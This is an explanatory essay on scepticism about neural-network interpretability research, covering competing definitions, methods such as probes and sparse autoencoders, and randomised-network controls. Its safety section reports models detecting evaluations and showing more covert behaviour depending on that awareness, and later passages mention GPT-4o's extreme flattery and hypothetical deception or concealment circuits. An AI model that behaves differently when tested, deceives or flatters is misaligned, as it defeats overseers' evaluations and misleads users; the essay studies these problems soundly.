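# Doubts about the legitimacy of neural-network interpretability research, and what they mean for AI safety

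## What interpretability research is and what sceptics doubt

Interpretability research aims to explain how a trained neural network produces its outputs. Engineers choose an architecture and a training procedure, and the procedure adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the outputs are good enough. The research is needed because nobody writes down the method the finished network uses to solve its task, and nobody can see that method by looking at the numbers.

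Researchers were trying to find out what neural networks learn before the networks had practical success. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites studies from the 1980s and early 1990s. By their account, modern work began with the image classifiers of the early 2010s and later spread to language models. The classifiers' first layers were found to detect edges, while deeper layers responded to more complex patterns. Much recent work is in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to identify the internal computations that cause a network's behaviour. Concern about AI safety has been a major motive for this research.

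Some researchers, including several in the field, doubt that interpretability research is well founded. One objection is that "interpretability" has no agreed definition. Another is that popular methods give convincing explanations of networks that have learned nothing, or that several incompatible explanations fit the same network. Some people also think large networks are too complicated to explain in a way a person could follow. Judging these objections requires some knowledge of what interpretability researchers do.

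### A network worked by hand

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic. A toy spam filter, for example, might have two inputs: the number of links in an email, and a 1 if the sender is in the recipient's address book or a 0 if not. Two hidden units, or neurons, sit between the inputs and the output. Neuron A subtracts twice the address-book input from the number of links and replaces any negative result with zero. Neuron B copies the address-book input. The output, a spam score, is twice A's value minus B's value.

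The multipliers in this recipe are the network's weights. Training sets them, and afterwards they stay the same for every email. The numbers that A and B produce for a particular email are activations, which change with the input. An email with three links from a stranger gives A = 3 and B = 0, so the score is 6. The same email from a friend gives A = 1 and B = 1, so the score drops to 1.

Here it is easy to see what the neurons do. A, for example, counts links and lowers the count for known senders. Language models such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude can't be interpreted this quickly. They are transformers, which turn each piece of text into a long list of numbers and pass that list through many layers. Every layer contains an attention module, which moves information between positions in the text, and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron), which transforms the numbers at each position separately.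 A neuron in a transformer is one unit in the middle of an MLP.

Many of these neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several seemingly unrelated things. Researchers have therefore looked for a better unit than the neuron. They call it a feature, a property of the input or of the computation that the network represents internally. A popular explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, the idea that a network stores more features than it has neurons by letting them overlap. Superposition is still a hypothesis, and Barez and colleagues cite work from 2024 in which polysemantic neurons arose even though there were enough neurons for each feature to have its own.

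### The main methods

A saliency map scores each part of one input to the network, such as each pixel or word, by how strongly it influences one output. For the friend's email in the toy filter, one more link would raise the spam score by 2, while the address-book entry lowers it by 5, so the map would mark the sender as more influential. The map gives no information about neurons A and B.

A probe is a small classifier. Researchers train it on activations from labelled examples to predict some property, then measure how often it is right. A probe on the toy filter would predict without error whether the sender is known, because B encodes exactly that. It would be just as accurate if the filter's output ignored B. High accuracy shows that the activations contain the information, but not whether the network uses it.

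A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network, trained on a great many activations from one place in the first. It rewrites each set of activations as a combination of a few learned features out of a very large stock. In the standard version, training minimises

‖h − D(z)‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where h stands for the original activations, z for the strengths of the features, and D(z) for the activations rebuilt from those features. The left-hand term punishes bad reconstruction. The right-hand term punishes the use of many features at once, and λ sets the exchange rate between the two. What comes out, for any input, is a short list of active features without names. A person or another language model then has to name each one by looking at the texts that activate it most.

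Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, writes in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that the company found over 30 million features in its model Claude 3 Sonnet, and that even a small model may hold a billion or more concepts. Researchers can also strengthen or weaken a feature. When Anthropic amplified one for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model kept mentioning the bridge in unrelated conversations.

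In activation patching, a researcher runs the same network on two inputs, copies an internal activation from one run into the other, lets the rest of the computation proceed, and measures how much the output changes. Copying A = 3 from the run on the stranger's email into the run on the friend's email raises the spam score from 1 to 5. Copying B = 0 instead raises it only to 2. So A accounts for most of the difference between the two emails' scores. This is evidence about causes, which the probe and the saliency map did not provide.

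A circuit is a subset of a network's components said to carry out a particular task. The researcher starts with the whole network and some prompts that exercise the task, removes connections whose replacement hardly changes the output, and diagrams what remains. Amodei gives the example of a model asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. A "Dallas" feature triggers a "Texas" feature, and "Texas" together with "capital" leads to "Austin". Such diagrams are rarely complete. Barez and colleagues estimate that a circuit typically accounts for 60 to 80% of the variation in the behaviour it is meant to explain.

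### Why safety researchers want to look inside

The safety case for interpretability research begins with the fact that a model may behave differently in a test than in use. The think tank IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* points out that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all tie decisions about releasing models to thresholds that tests inform. Yet recent models often detect that they are being tested. Fortune (2025), citing Anthropic's technical report, reported this of Claude Sonnet 4.5, and according to The Information, Anthropic's later Mythos model mentioned more often than its predecessors that it was being tested. In an experiment described in the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, covert behaviour became more common when researchers deleted a model's written reasoning about being tested, and less common when they inserted such reasoning. *Models may behave worse when eval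 aware* finds that whether detecting a test improves or worsens behaviour depends on what the model thinks the test is for. Either way, the test becomes a poor guide to how the model behaves in use, especially when researchers are looking for deceit. Amodei compares relying on outward behaviour to detect deceit with asking people whether they are terrorists. A method that worked on activations directly might detect what the outputs don't show.

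### Legitimacy, usefulness and safety value

Arguments about interpretability often run three questions together, and a good deal of confusion clears up once they are apart.

Legitimacy is about whether an interpretability claim can be true or false, and whether anyone could test it. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a thought experiment in which a model translates "the doctor" into Spanish and has to pick a gender. One neuron determines whether it picks the masculine "el". Suppose all the doctors in the training data are men and all the men are doctors. Then "this neuron responds to doctors" and "this neuron responds to men" fit the data equally well, although the first reading suggests a biased model and the second does not. Only inputs that break this pattern, such as a man who is a baker, can show which reading is right.

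Lee and colleagues conclude from cases like this that interpretability claims should be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. They rate four families of methods against those standards and find none that meets all three. Sparse autoencoders fail on reproducibility, probes pass on it but get only a "maybe" on the other two, and explanations from attention patterns fail all three. These ratings are a position paper's judgements, so they are weaker evidence than measurements would be. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) proposes fixing a numerical pass mark before the analysis starts. Without one, a sceptic cannot tell whether a researcher has found a mechanism or fitted a story to noise, and a researcher can quietly replace a failed claim with a weaker one that passes.

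A separate question is whether the work is useful, meaning that it lets someone do something, such as repair a fault or build a better model, that they could not do as easily without it. An explanation can be true but useless, like the complete account of the toy spam filter, which nobody needs. An intervention can also be useful when the explanation behind it is wrong or missing. For example, adding a certain set of numbers to a model's activations may reliably change its behaviour even if nobody knows what those numbers represent. Atticus Geiger, who works on the theory of such interventions, says in the talk *State of Interpretability & Ideas for Scaling Up* that he considers the core of mechanistic interpretability to be basic science, the reverse-engineering of networks into algorithms, rather than prediction and control. Someone who holds that view can concede every argument about usefulness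 and still think the field is sound.

The value of interpretability research for safety depends on whether its evidence could form part of the basis for deciding whether to release a model. This is a stricter standard than legitimacy in one respect, because the decision-maker often needs to know that something is absent. Barez and colleagues imagine a team that reports finding no deception circuit after examining 30% of a model's computations. The report could be true even if the circuit is in the other 70%. But safety doesn't always require an explanation of the mechanism. An alarm that reads activations and goes off at the right times is useful without one, provided someone has checked how often it is wrong.

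### Potts's inventory of sceptical positions

No single critic raises every doubt about interpretability research. Christopher Potts, a Stanford linguist who works on interpretability and calls it one of his favourite research areas, collected the objections he often hears in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025). He wrote it in August 2025 for a meeting organised by Anthropic and the interpretability company Goodfire. It gives six sceptical positions and answers each.

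The most sweeping doubt is that interpretability cannot be achieved in any meaningful sense. Some people think the best models are bound to be the least interpretable. Others think that faithful explanations, meaning ones that describe the computation the network really performs, grow so fast with a system's complexity that they become useless. Potts replies that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that we made, so understanding them ought to be easier than understanding living things, which biologists have not given up on. The point that we made them is weaker than it sounds, because people design the training but not what the network learns from it. A better argument is that researchers can read and alter a network's internal states in a way no biologist can with a brain. But this access doesn't resolve the worry about size, because an explanation could be correct in every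 detail and still be too long for anyone to use. Potts also accepts that current approaches may not be the ones that succeed.

Four of the positions concern usefulness. One holds that analysis is overrated because AI is engineering, where results come first and theory can wait. Potts replies that structural engineers need models of wind shear. Another holds that interpretability is merely analysis. He replies that the best techniques can also improve models, and that anyone who excludes those improvements has defined the field too narrowly. Other sceptics see no improvements, and he gives them two examples. In 2013 Zeiler and Fergus used a new method of attributing outputs to inputs to find a state-of-the-art image classifier. The discovery of induction heads, attention components that help a model continue a repeated sequence, led to better designs for a rival kind of network.

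The remaining objection about usefulness is based on Rich Sutton's "Bitter Lesson", the thesis that simple methods with more computing power always end up beating systems built on human knowledge. On this view, any hand-crafted designs that come out of interpretability research will lose. Potts denies that the research has to lead to such designs. Researchers who studied how transformers keep track of word order found encodings that scaled better than the old ones and helped make today's very long inputs possible. Scaling up the old encodings would not have been enough.

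He mostly concedes the last position, that interpretability is not helping with AI safety. He is hopeful about the long run, but thinks the safety gains so far have come mainly from behavioural tests, adjustments to training and sound software design. If his own livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, he would rely in the near term on large teams trying to make it misbehave. He would also invest seriously in interpretability, for when such tests begin to fail. He recommends, among other things, that the field diversify away from safety. In 2026, Barez and colleagues still described the assumption that mechanistic understanding makes systems safer as largely untested.

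The claim of impossibility is the only item on the list that challenges whether interpretability findings are true. The list omits the objections about networks that have learned nothing and about rival explanations of the same network. A sceptic could accept all of Potts's replies about usefulness and still hold those objections.

His replies also depend on how broadly he defines "interpretability". He includes informal, ad hoc analysis of how networks behave when he credits the field with improving models, but excludes it when he discusses safety. He therefore treats an episode of extreme flattery in OpenAI's GPT-4o as a case where interpretability played no part, although people found its causes through that kind of analysis. Finding those causes counts as a success for the field under the broad definition, but under the narrow one the field may lose credit for the word-order encodings.

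## Whether "interpretability" has an agreed meaning

Researchers were complaining about the word "interpretability" long before Potts used it in two ways. The best-known complaint is *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), by the machine-learning researcher Zachary Lipton. Lipton observed that people kept calling models interpretable without defining the term. He suggested that either everyone agreed on a definition that nobody had written down, or the term was ill-defined and claims about interpretability had a "quasi-scientific character". After reviewing the literature, he concluded that the term was ill-defined.

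People wanted interpretable models for very different purposes. Some wanted to be able to trust a model, others hoped to learn about causes in the world, and others worried about fairness. Lipton argued that in each case, the score that training improves differs from what the model's users care about. One of his examples, from work by Rich Caruana and colleagues, is a model that predicted a lower risk of dying from pneumonia for patients with asthma. Asthmatic patients in the records did die less often, because hospitals had treated them more aggressively. A hospital that used the model to decide who could wait would have withdrawn the treatment that lowered their risk, and no test on past records would have exposed the problem. An explanation that exposes this fault may not help someone who wants to contest a loan decision, so calling a model "interpretable" doesn't specify which of these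 people it would satisfy.

Lipton separated four things that people meant by "interpretability". A model is simulatable if a person can take the input and the weights and work through the whole calculation in a reasonable time. It is decomposable if every input, weight and intermediate step has an intuitive meaning. It has algorithmic transparency if someone can prove that training will settle on a unique solution. Post-hoc explanations, such as a saliency map or a list of similar past cases, give people useful information from a finished model without explaining how it works.

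### A linear model and a small network

These notions can give opposite verdicts on the same pair of models. Suppose a hospital predicts the risk of a relapse from the activity of 10,000 genes. It multiplies each gene's activity by a weight and adds up the results:

risk = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₀₀₀₀x₁₀₀₀₀

This is a linear model, which people often present as the interpretable alternative to a neural network. *The Myth of Model Interpretability* (KDnuggets, 2015) was among the early articles to question that practice. The toy spam filter, by comparison, is a network with two inputs and two hidden neurons.

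The network has much greater simulatability than the hospital's model. A person can work out the network's spam score in about five small steps, but would need almost fourteen hours to do the hospital model's calculation for a single patient, at one multiplication every five seconds.

The linear model is more algorithmically transparent than the network. Given data from enough patients, its training provably ends at one best set of weights. There is no such guarantee for the network. If neuron A starts out producing zero for every email, the usual training procedure gets no signal about how to change it, and A stays useless.

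Decomposability is harder to judge. The linear model seems decomposable because each weight belongs to one gene, but Lipton warns that such weights are fragile. For example, a model may link flu vaccination with a higher or lower risk of flu depending on whether its other inputs include old age. The toy network is decomposable because its neurons have simple roles, though another network of the same size might not be.

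Which of the two is more interpretable therefore depends on the definition. Lipton (2017), in *The Doctor Just Won't Accept That!*, made the same point about people. A linear model is simple but does not explain what in the world its predictions depend on, while a human decision-maker is complex but can often explain this. Lipton argued that both enthusiasts and detractors had gone wrong by failing to fix a definition. Enthusiasts called their models interpretable because the pictures looked good, and detractors dismissed the whole enterprise because humans are supposedly uninterpretable too. He proposed that anyone who claims interpretability should choose a specific sense. If they mean a form of transparency, they can show it directly. If they mean post-hoc explanation, they should state its purpose and give evidence that it serves that purpose.

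### Interpretability as something to test

Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim tried to give "interpretability" a meaning through evaluation. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017), they argue that the evaluation should match the claim, as it does elsewhere in machine learning. For example, someone who claims to have built a strong game-playing program can test it against a strong human. According to *Explaining Explanations* (2018), they think people need interpretability when a problem is incompletely formulated. This is close to Lipton's point about the gap between the training score and the real goal.

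They distinguish three types of test. In an application-grounded evaluation, real users do the real task. *Interpretability and Explainability* (2020) gives the example of doctors making diagnoses with a system's help, whose performance researchers can compare with a reasonable baseline. A human-grounded evaluation also uses human participants but gives them a simpler task. *Explain To Decide* (2023) includes among the options forward simulation, where participants predict the model's output for a given input, and counterfactual simulation, where they work out what change to the input would produce a different output. A functionally grounded evaluation has no participants, and the researcher instead scores models on a formal proxy for interpretability, such as the depth of a decision tree.

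*Explanation from Specification* (2020) quotes Doshi-Velez and Kim as recommending that stand-in mainly for kinds of model that someone has already validated, and as admitting that the challenge is to choose it. Lipton denied that decision trees are interpretable just because they are trees, and the same objection applies to a researcher who skips the validation. To find good stand-ins, Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed that researchers fill in a large table with each method's performance on each real task, then look for a few hidden factors behind the pattern. One factor might be whether the task requires an understanding of the whole model or of a single decision. The results would then help determine what "interpretable" should mean.

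The scheme makes a vague claim testable, but it mostly tests whether an explanation helps people, and an explanation can do that without being faithful to the network's computation. Doctors might diagnose better with a display that highlights suspicious parts of a scan even if the network had relied on something else entirely. Participants in a forward simulation might predict most outputs from a rule of thumb that has little to do with how the network produces them.

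### Krishnan's objection and the replies

The philosopher Maya Krishnan went further in 2020 and argued that the "black box problem" is badly posed. According to Pedeferri's summary in *Against Interpretability* (2021), she reasons that defining an interpretable system as one that people can understand doesn't help, because it leaves unclear whether they have to understand the prediction, the inner workings, or the justification for the prediction. An account of the inner workings may not justify the prediction. A person who explained an answer by describing how their neurons were firing could be correct and still give no reason for the answer. Krishnan thinks that a causal account of a neural network often has the same defect.

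Krishnan would rather discuss the goals behind interpretability directly. People ask for interpretability because they want decisions to be justified, for example, or free of discrimination, and there may be other ways to achieve that. A lender who wants to know whether a model treats men and women differently can submit pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's sex. In her view, researchers who treat interpretability as the problem mistake one possible solution for the problem itself. She does not claim to have made a decisive case for abandoning the concept.

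Beisbart and Räz (2022), in *Philosophy of science at sea*, find Krishnan's conclusion "too quick". They reply that interpretability may be worth having for its own sake and may also be an all-purpose means, like money. The comparison with money is only half convincing, because different kinds of interpretability seem to serve different purposes. A proof that training converges, for example, is no use to a rejected loan applicant. A better reply where safety is concerned is that a test like the lender's is less reliable for a model that can detect it, and evidence from inside the model may then be hard to replace.

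Räz (2024), in *ML interpretability*, defends the concept at more length. He narrows the question to how well someone can grasp the function that a trained model computes, meaning which outputs go with which inputs. Then he examines four kinds of model that statisticians regard as interpretable. In a linear model, the same change in an input always produces the same change in the output. A generalised additive model relaxes this and has the form

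f(X) = α + f₁(X₁) + … + fₙ(Xₙ)

where α is a constant and each fᵢ may be a curve. Since each curve depends on only one input, a person can plot them separately and add up what they show. Decision trees work quite differently, by dividing the possible inputs into regions with a series of yes-or-no questions. The fourth kind, called MARS, combines aspects of linear models and trees.

Räz concludes that a function gets harder to grasp with more inputs, a larger model, more complicated responses to single inputs, and more complicated interactions between inputs. In the toy spam filter, inputs interact because one more link raises a stranger's score by 2 but doesn't change the score of a friend who has sent only one link. There is no fixed way to weigh these four dimensions against each other. A small tree may involve interactions among several inputs and still be easy to follow. Räz therefore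 agrees with Lipton that interpretability is not a single thing, but denies that this makes it ill-defined. Mathematicians also prove different propositions by different methods, and it is still clear what makes a proof acceptable. Räz adds that every kind of model gets harder to grasp as it gains inputs, so the difficulty of grasping a linear model with thousands of them is not a special objection to linear models.

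Räz makes a good case for the models he examined, but the analogy with proof helps less with neural networks. Mathematicians who use different methods share a standard for accepting the result, while Räz concedes that the means of interpreting many models don't exist yet. Deep networks do badly on all four of his dimensions. He also deliberately leaves aside most questions about a model's inner workings, which mechanistic interpretability studies.

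### The senses of "mechanistic"

The narrower term "mechanistic interpretability" is no clearer. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) describes four uses of it. In the strictest, it means research that uses causal methods, such as activation patching, to identify the causal mechanisms inside a network that turn inputs into outputs. Many researchers apply the term to any study of a network's internals, including probes that show only a correlation. The other two uses depend on who did the work. Some people mean research from a particular community with roots in AI safety, and others mean all interpretability research, especially on language models.

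Saphra and Wiegreffe trace the confusion to how the field grew. Chris Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" and first used it publicly in 2020, in a series of posts by OpenAI researchers about image classifiers. Interpretability work on images then consisted mostly of saliency maps, which were attracting criticism, and Olah wanted to set the study of circuits apart from them. The distinction was real at the time, but the new community soon moved on to language models, where other researchers had been studying neurons, attention and probes for years, sometimes with causal tests. The newcomers mostly published on blogs and forums, and many established researchers did not know about them. When the two groups met, the established researchers complained that the newcomers were reinventing their tools. Many of them later adopted the label anyway because it had begun to attract students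 and funding.

By then researchers did not use the word "mechanistic" consistently. Neel Nanda, a leading figure in the newer community, wrote a popular guide that counted activation patching as mechanistic, but not the paper he credited with the technique. Saliency methods, which Olah had wanted to exclude, became part of the mechanistic toolkit. Some researchers now propose a stricter definition, under which an explanation must trace a complete causal path from input to output. That would exclude most of the early work, including the discovery of induction heads, which covers only one component of the path. A reader therefore can't tell from the word "mechanistic" whether anyone has tested a causal claim.

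### Whether the field has a paradigm

People in the field often call interpretability "pre-paradigmatic". The term goes back to Thomas Kuhn, for whom a paradigm is a shared set of concepts, methods and standards that lets scientists solve puzzles. Daniel Tan, in *mech interp lacks good paradigms*, takes from Kuhn the idea that research without a paradigm is little more than collecting facts at random. He imagines an observer who measures a quantity that rises when a system gets warmer and also when two gases mix, and who decides that it must be polysemantic. The quantity is evidently entropy, and it seems to combine unrelated things only to someone who lacks that concept. What counts as one job for a neuron could likewise depend on the observer's concepts.

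Sharkey (2025) disagrees in *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*, arguing that the field inherited a paradigm from computational neuroscience and connectionism, which models thought using networks of simple units. This paradigm includes the ideas that networks represent things, that a representation can be spread over many neurons, and that researchers can learn what a part does by disabling it. Sharkey sees two waves of work within it. The first studied individual neurons until polysemantic ones made this difficult. The second began around 2022 and turned to superposition and sparse autoencoders, and he thinks it is now in crisis. For example, small autoencoders miss some features, and the features that larger ones find are not basic units. The main problem is that "feature" has no satisfactory definition, and Sharkey suspects that many of the field's other conceptual problems follow from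 this.

He also concedes that the question is partly subjective, and that someone who thinks of the field as a branch of machine learning could reasonably call it pre-paradigmatic. Both men think the present concepts are inadequate, and they disagree mainly about whether such concepts deserve to be called a paradigm. The answer doesn't affect how hard Sharkey's unsolved problems are.

### What philosophers might clarify

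*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) argues that some of those problems may be partly conceptual. Researchers sometimes use "feature" for something inside the network, such as a particular pattern of activations, and sometimes for what it represents, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Philosophers call the pattern the vehicle of the representation and the bridge its content. The distinction matters when counting a model's features, for instance, because the number of patterns need not equal the number of things the model can represent.

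Williams and colleagues also question the assumption that every network has one correct breakdown into parts. Biologists describe the same animal in terms of organs, cells or molecules, and no level is the only real one. If networks are similar, the best breakdown would be whichever one suits the purpose, such as controlling a model's outputs or detecting deception. A larger autoencoder often splits a feature into several narrower ones. On this view the splitting may not be a fault, though researchers tend to see it as a sign that they haven't found the true features yet.

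This is a useful corrective, but it doesn't make every decomposition acceptable. Biologists can explain which cells make up a liver and how those cells perform its functions. Researchers have to find out by experiment whether the features from a small autoencoder are related to those from a large one in a similarly orderly way.

Researchers also need to define "deception". On a standard philosophical view, deceiving someone means intentionally causing them to believe something false, and whether language models have intentions is controversial. Researchers could adopt a weaker definition that covers any output that predictably misleads users. But they could then establish deception from a model's outputs and their effects, which would remove a main reason for looking inside the model. They would also need to distinguish between kinds of concealment. Williams and colleagues imagine one circuit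 that hides from regulators a model's ability to write malware, and another that withholds the home addresses of public figures. A detector that flagged concealed information might flag both, although only the malware circuit is a reason for alarm.

### A definition by symmetries

In January 2026, Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues argued in *Position* that existing definitions of interpretability are not "actionable", meaning that nobody can derive rules for building models from them. They proposed a mathematical definition in terms of four symmetries, which are properties that stay the same under certain transformations.

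Their basic condition resembles Doshi-Velez and Kim's forward simulation. Let f be the model, g a person's mental model of it, and τ a translation from the model's terms into the person's. Then for every input x

τ(f(x)) = g(τ(x))

In other words, running the model and translating its answer should give the same result as translating the input and letting the person predict. Nobody could check this case by case. Even a black-and-white image of ten by ten pixels has 2¹⁰⁰ possible versions, or about 10³⁰. (Barbiero and colleagues call this more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, which is wrong by some fifty orders of magnitude, but it is certainly too many to check.)

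The other three conditions keep the check manageable and make the translation sound. The model must work from a summary of the input that keeps only what matters for the output. Its variables must match the person's concepts, as "noir" matches "black" because both words pick out the same objects. The model must also have a structure that the person can reason about. A student who can reason only about straight lines won't follow a model with a squared term, though a researcher might.

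A model counts as interpretable only if it meets all four conditions. This excludes a lot, including sparse autoencoders, which fail the condition on structure, and decision trees whose inputs are raw pixels.

One objection is that interpretability can't have a universal definition because it depends on the user and the task. Barbiero and colleagues answer that three of their conditions already refer to a particular human, so the definition can be universal even though what counts as interpretable varies from person to person. This answers the objection as stated, but someone still has to specify which mental models a given doctor or engineer can use, and the proposal takes this as given. Lipton's "reasonable" time has the same problem. The claim that four symmetries are enough is also still a hypothesis, which Barbiero and colleagues ask other researchers to validate.

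The definition is also of limited use for mechanistic interpretability because it sorts models into interpretable and uninterpretable ones, whereas mechanistic researchers usually study an existing model and make specific claims about it. The claim that one neuron in a large language model controls the choice between "el" and "la" can be true or false even if the model fails all four conditions.

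### What a definition would settle

Lipton argues that enthusiasts and detractors of interpretability both go wrong because they lack definitions. If missing definitions were the only cause of scepticism, it should disappear once everyone agreed on what the words mean.

Agreed definitions would settle many disputes. People could decide whether linear models are more interpretable than networks by choosing a sense of the word and checking each model against it. They could agree on whether a study that only uses probes is mechanistic, and on whether interpretability deserves credit for explaining GPT-4o's flattery. The dispute about paradigms would end too. Clear definitions would also answer sceptics whose only objection is that "this model is interpretable" has no clear meaning.

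Research on lie detection, as Williams and colleagues recount it, is a less clear-cut case. In 2023 two teams reported that they could decode from a model's activations whether a statement was true, and one of them described this as extracting the model's internal belief. The philosophers Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann objected on conceptual grounds that a state that carries information is a belief only if the system uses it, in a way that fits its content, to produce behaviour. They also found that the existing probes did not generalise properly, a problem that no definition of "belief" can fix. Marks and Tegmark then assembled new datasets to address the poor generalisation. The definition also helped them choose an experiment, in which they altered the activations to see whether the outputs changed as they should.

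An agreed definition of "interpretability" would hardly affect other doubts. Readers of Lee and colleagues' thought experiment all understand the words "doctor" and "man", so the rival interpretations of the neuron don't come from confusion about what the words mean, and only new evidence can decide between them.

Defining "interpretable" precisely might even make the worry about size worse. While the term remains vague, people can hope that a network with billions of weights will somehow qualify. If it means "simulatable", the network plainly doesn't qualify, and a sceptic would happily accept that definition.

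A definition also doesn't stop methods from producing plausible explanations of randomised networks, which have learned nothing. Researchers already know what they mean by a faithful explanation. But if a method explains a network with random weights as convincingly as a trained one, they need some other reason to believe its explanation of the trained network.

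## Explanations that look right when nothing was learned

Researchers can check whether a method produces spurious explanations by running it on a network that has learned nothing. They keep the trained network's architecture, replace its weights with random numbers, and repeat the entire analysis with the same inputs and scoring. For a probe, that means training a new probe on the randomised network's activations. For a sparse autoencoder, it means training a new autoencoder, naming its features and scoring those names. If the two networks score about the same, the trained network's score is not evidence of learning.

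A randomised version of the toy spam filter can pass such a test easily. Suppose neuron A happens to add the number of links to three times the address-book input, while neuron B adds twice the number of links to the address-book input. Then 2A − B is always 5 for a known sender and 0 for a stranger, so a probe can tell them apart without error. The address-book information was already in the filter's input, and the random arithmetic mixed it with the number of links but left it recoverable.

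### The dead salmon

Failures of this kind got their nickname from brain imaging. A functional MRI scanner divides the brain into thousands of small cubes, or voxels, and records a signal related to blood oxygen in each. Researchers then test whether each voxel's signal changes while the subject does a task. In *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon* (2009), Bennett, Baird and colleagues put a dead salmon in the scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it what each person was feeling.

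Bennett and colleagues tested 8,064 voxels at a threshold of p < 0.001, which a voxel with no real response passes one time in a thousand. Sixteen voxels passed, several of them in a cluster inside the brain cavity. Chance alone would produce about eight on average, and false positives tend to cluster because standard processing blurs neighbouring voxels together. When the researchers applied either of two standard corrections for the number of tests, no voxel passed, even at much laxer thresholds.

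Every major software package already included corrections for multiple tests. In the journal version, Bennett and colleagues reported that 67 of the 260 papers in *NeuroImage* in 2008 that used this type of analysis had not corrected for multiple tests. At one conference poster session, only 9 of 42 researchers had corrected for them. Bennett and colleagues suspected that people did not want to jeopardise their results, since a correction also makes real effects harder to detect.

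### Film reviews in a randomised BERT

Méloux and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, produced an equivalent of the salmon with BERT, an early language model from Google. They gave BERT random weights, so it had learned nothing, then fed it 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews and averaged the activations over each sentence. In every layer, they extracted the principal components, which are the directions along which the activations vary most, and tested whether each one was correlated with the review being positive or negative. Some of the correlations were significant at the 5% level.

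Some simple arithmetic shows how little this means. Suppose a researcher tests 50 components in each of 12 layers, or 600 in all, and none of them has any real connection with sentiment. The expected number of significant results is

600 × 0.05 = 30

If the 600 tests are independent, the probability of at least one false hit is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰⁰, which is only about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴ below 1. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. Each component then needs p < 0.05/600, or about 0.00008, and the chance of any false hit among the 600 is at most 5%. Méloux and colleagues deliberately left out the correction to show what a careless analysis produces, and they do not expect their correlations to remain significant with it.

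They also trained a probe on the randomised network's activations, and it predicted sentiment better than guessing. Correcting for multiple tests doesn't help here, because the probe may have found a real pattern. A randomised BERT turns each word into its own set of random numbers, so a review containing "dreadful" produces different activations from one containing "wonderful". The probe can learn which numbers go with which kind of review, using information that comes from the input, as in the randomised spam filter.

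### What to compare a probe's score with

A probe's accuracy therefore needs two comparisons. Beating random guessing shows that the activations contain the information, whereas beating randomised networks suggests that training made it easier to read. Méloux and colleagues turn the second comparison into a statistical test. The researcher trains probes on N randomised copies of the network, counts the number k that score at least as high as the probe on the trained network, and calculates

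p = (1 + k) / (N + 1)

With 100 randomised copies and none that match the trained network, the p-value is 1/101, or just under 0.01. Twenty copies are enough to get below 0.05. At a 5% threshold, the test will still pass up to one in twenty networks that have learned nothing.

They tried it on three tasks. For the film reviews, they trained probes on 1,000 sentences, using the ordinary trained BERT and 100 randomised copies. Every layer of the trained BERT did much better than guessing, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the randomised copies. For parts of speech, such as noun or verb, only the middle layers beat the randomised copies, and by far less than they beat a simple guess. The third task was predicting the latitude and longitude of places from their names, using the small language model Pythia-160m. The word representations that enter the first layer already accounted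 for about 45% of the variation in location. Random layers reduced this to about 38% by the end, and the trained layers' improvement over the random ones was clearly significant.

The geography finding shows that the test doesn't reject every result. The film-review finding doesn't prove that BERT learned nothing about sentiment, because averaging over a sentence favours information carried by single words, and a study of 1,000 sentences could miss a modest improvement. The later layers also outperformed the randomised copies by a wider margin. But the high accuracy alone would not have supported the claim that BERT had learned to represent sentiment.

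### Saliency maps that ignored the network

Researchers had been running this control on saliency maps for years. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) randomised an image classifier's weights from the top layer downwards and recomputed the maps at each step. Some methods gave very different maps, as they should, including the plain gradient, which measures how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly. Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM gave almost the same maps even after every layer had been randomised. An engineer using them to look for a fault in the network would have seen nearly the same picture whatever the fault was.

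The maps had looked convincing because they traced the outlines of objects, which people naturally regard as the important part of an image. Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps with the output of an edge detector, a program that finds outlines without using any network, and found the two strikingly similar.

Two other methods gave mixed results. Both multiply the gradient by the input in some way, and their maps still showed a recognizable bird after much of the network had become random. The pixels marked as counting for or against the answer had changed, but the map's overall shape was much the same. With an image of a handwritten digit on a black background, this happens because the background pixels are zero. Multiplying them by anything gives zero, so the digit shows through whatever the weights are.

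In a second experiment, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels before training. The network could then do well on its training images only by memorising them, and it did no better than guessing on new ones. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted plausible parts of the digits. Some designers of new methods now run these checks on their own work. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) randomised the layers of its image classifier step by step and found that the saliency maps changed a great deal, as they should if the method is sound.

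### A neuron with a different meaning in each dataset

Explanations of a fully trained network can also be illusory. A common way to interpret a neuron is to collect the sentences that activate it most and look for what they have in common. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, did this for neuron 221 in BERT's last layer, using several datasets. The top sentences from Quora questions were about the meaning of songs, those from Wikipedia described events and began with a date, and those from a collection of novels were about people taking out things like documents and business cards. A researcher with only one of these datasets would have found a clear, consistent pattern and drawn the wrong conclusion about what the neuron responds to.

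Bolukbasi and colleagues then looked for patterns in the top ten sentences for 25 neurons and for 33 random directions, meaning random weighted mixtures of all the neurons in the layer. For comparison, they included 29 sets of ten randomly chosen sentences. Two people judged each set, and both found a pattern for 80% of the neurons and 82% of the random directions, but for only 14% of the random sets of sentences. This suggests that the patterns were real, but because random directions showed them about as often as neurons did, finding one was no reason to think that a neuron was special.

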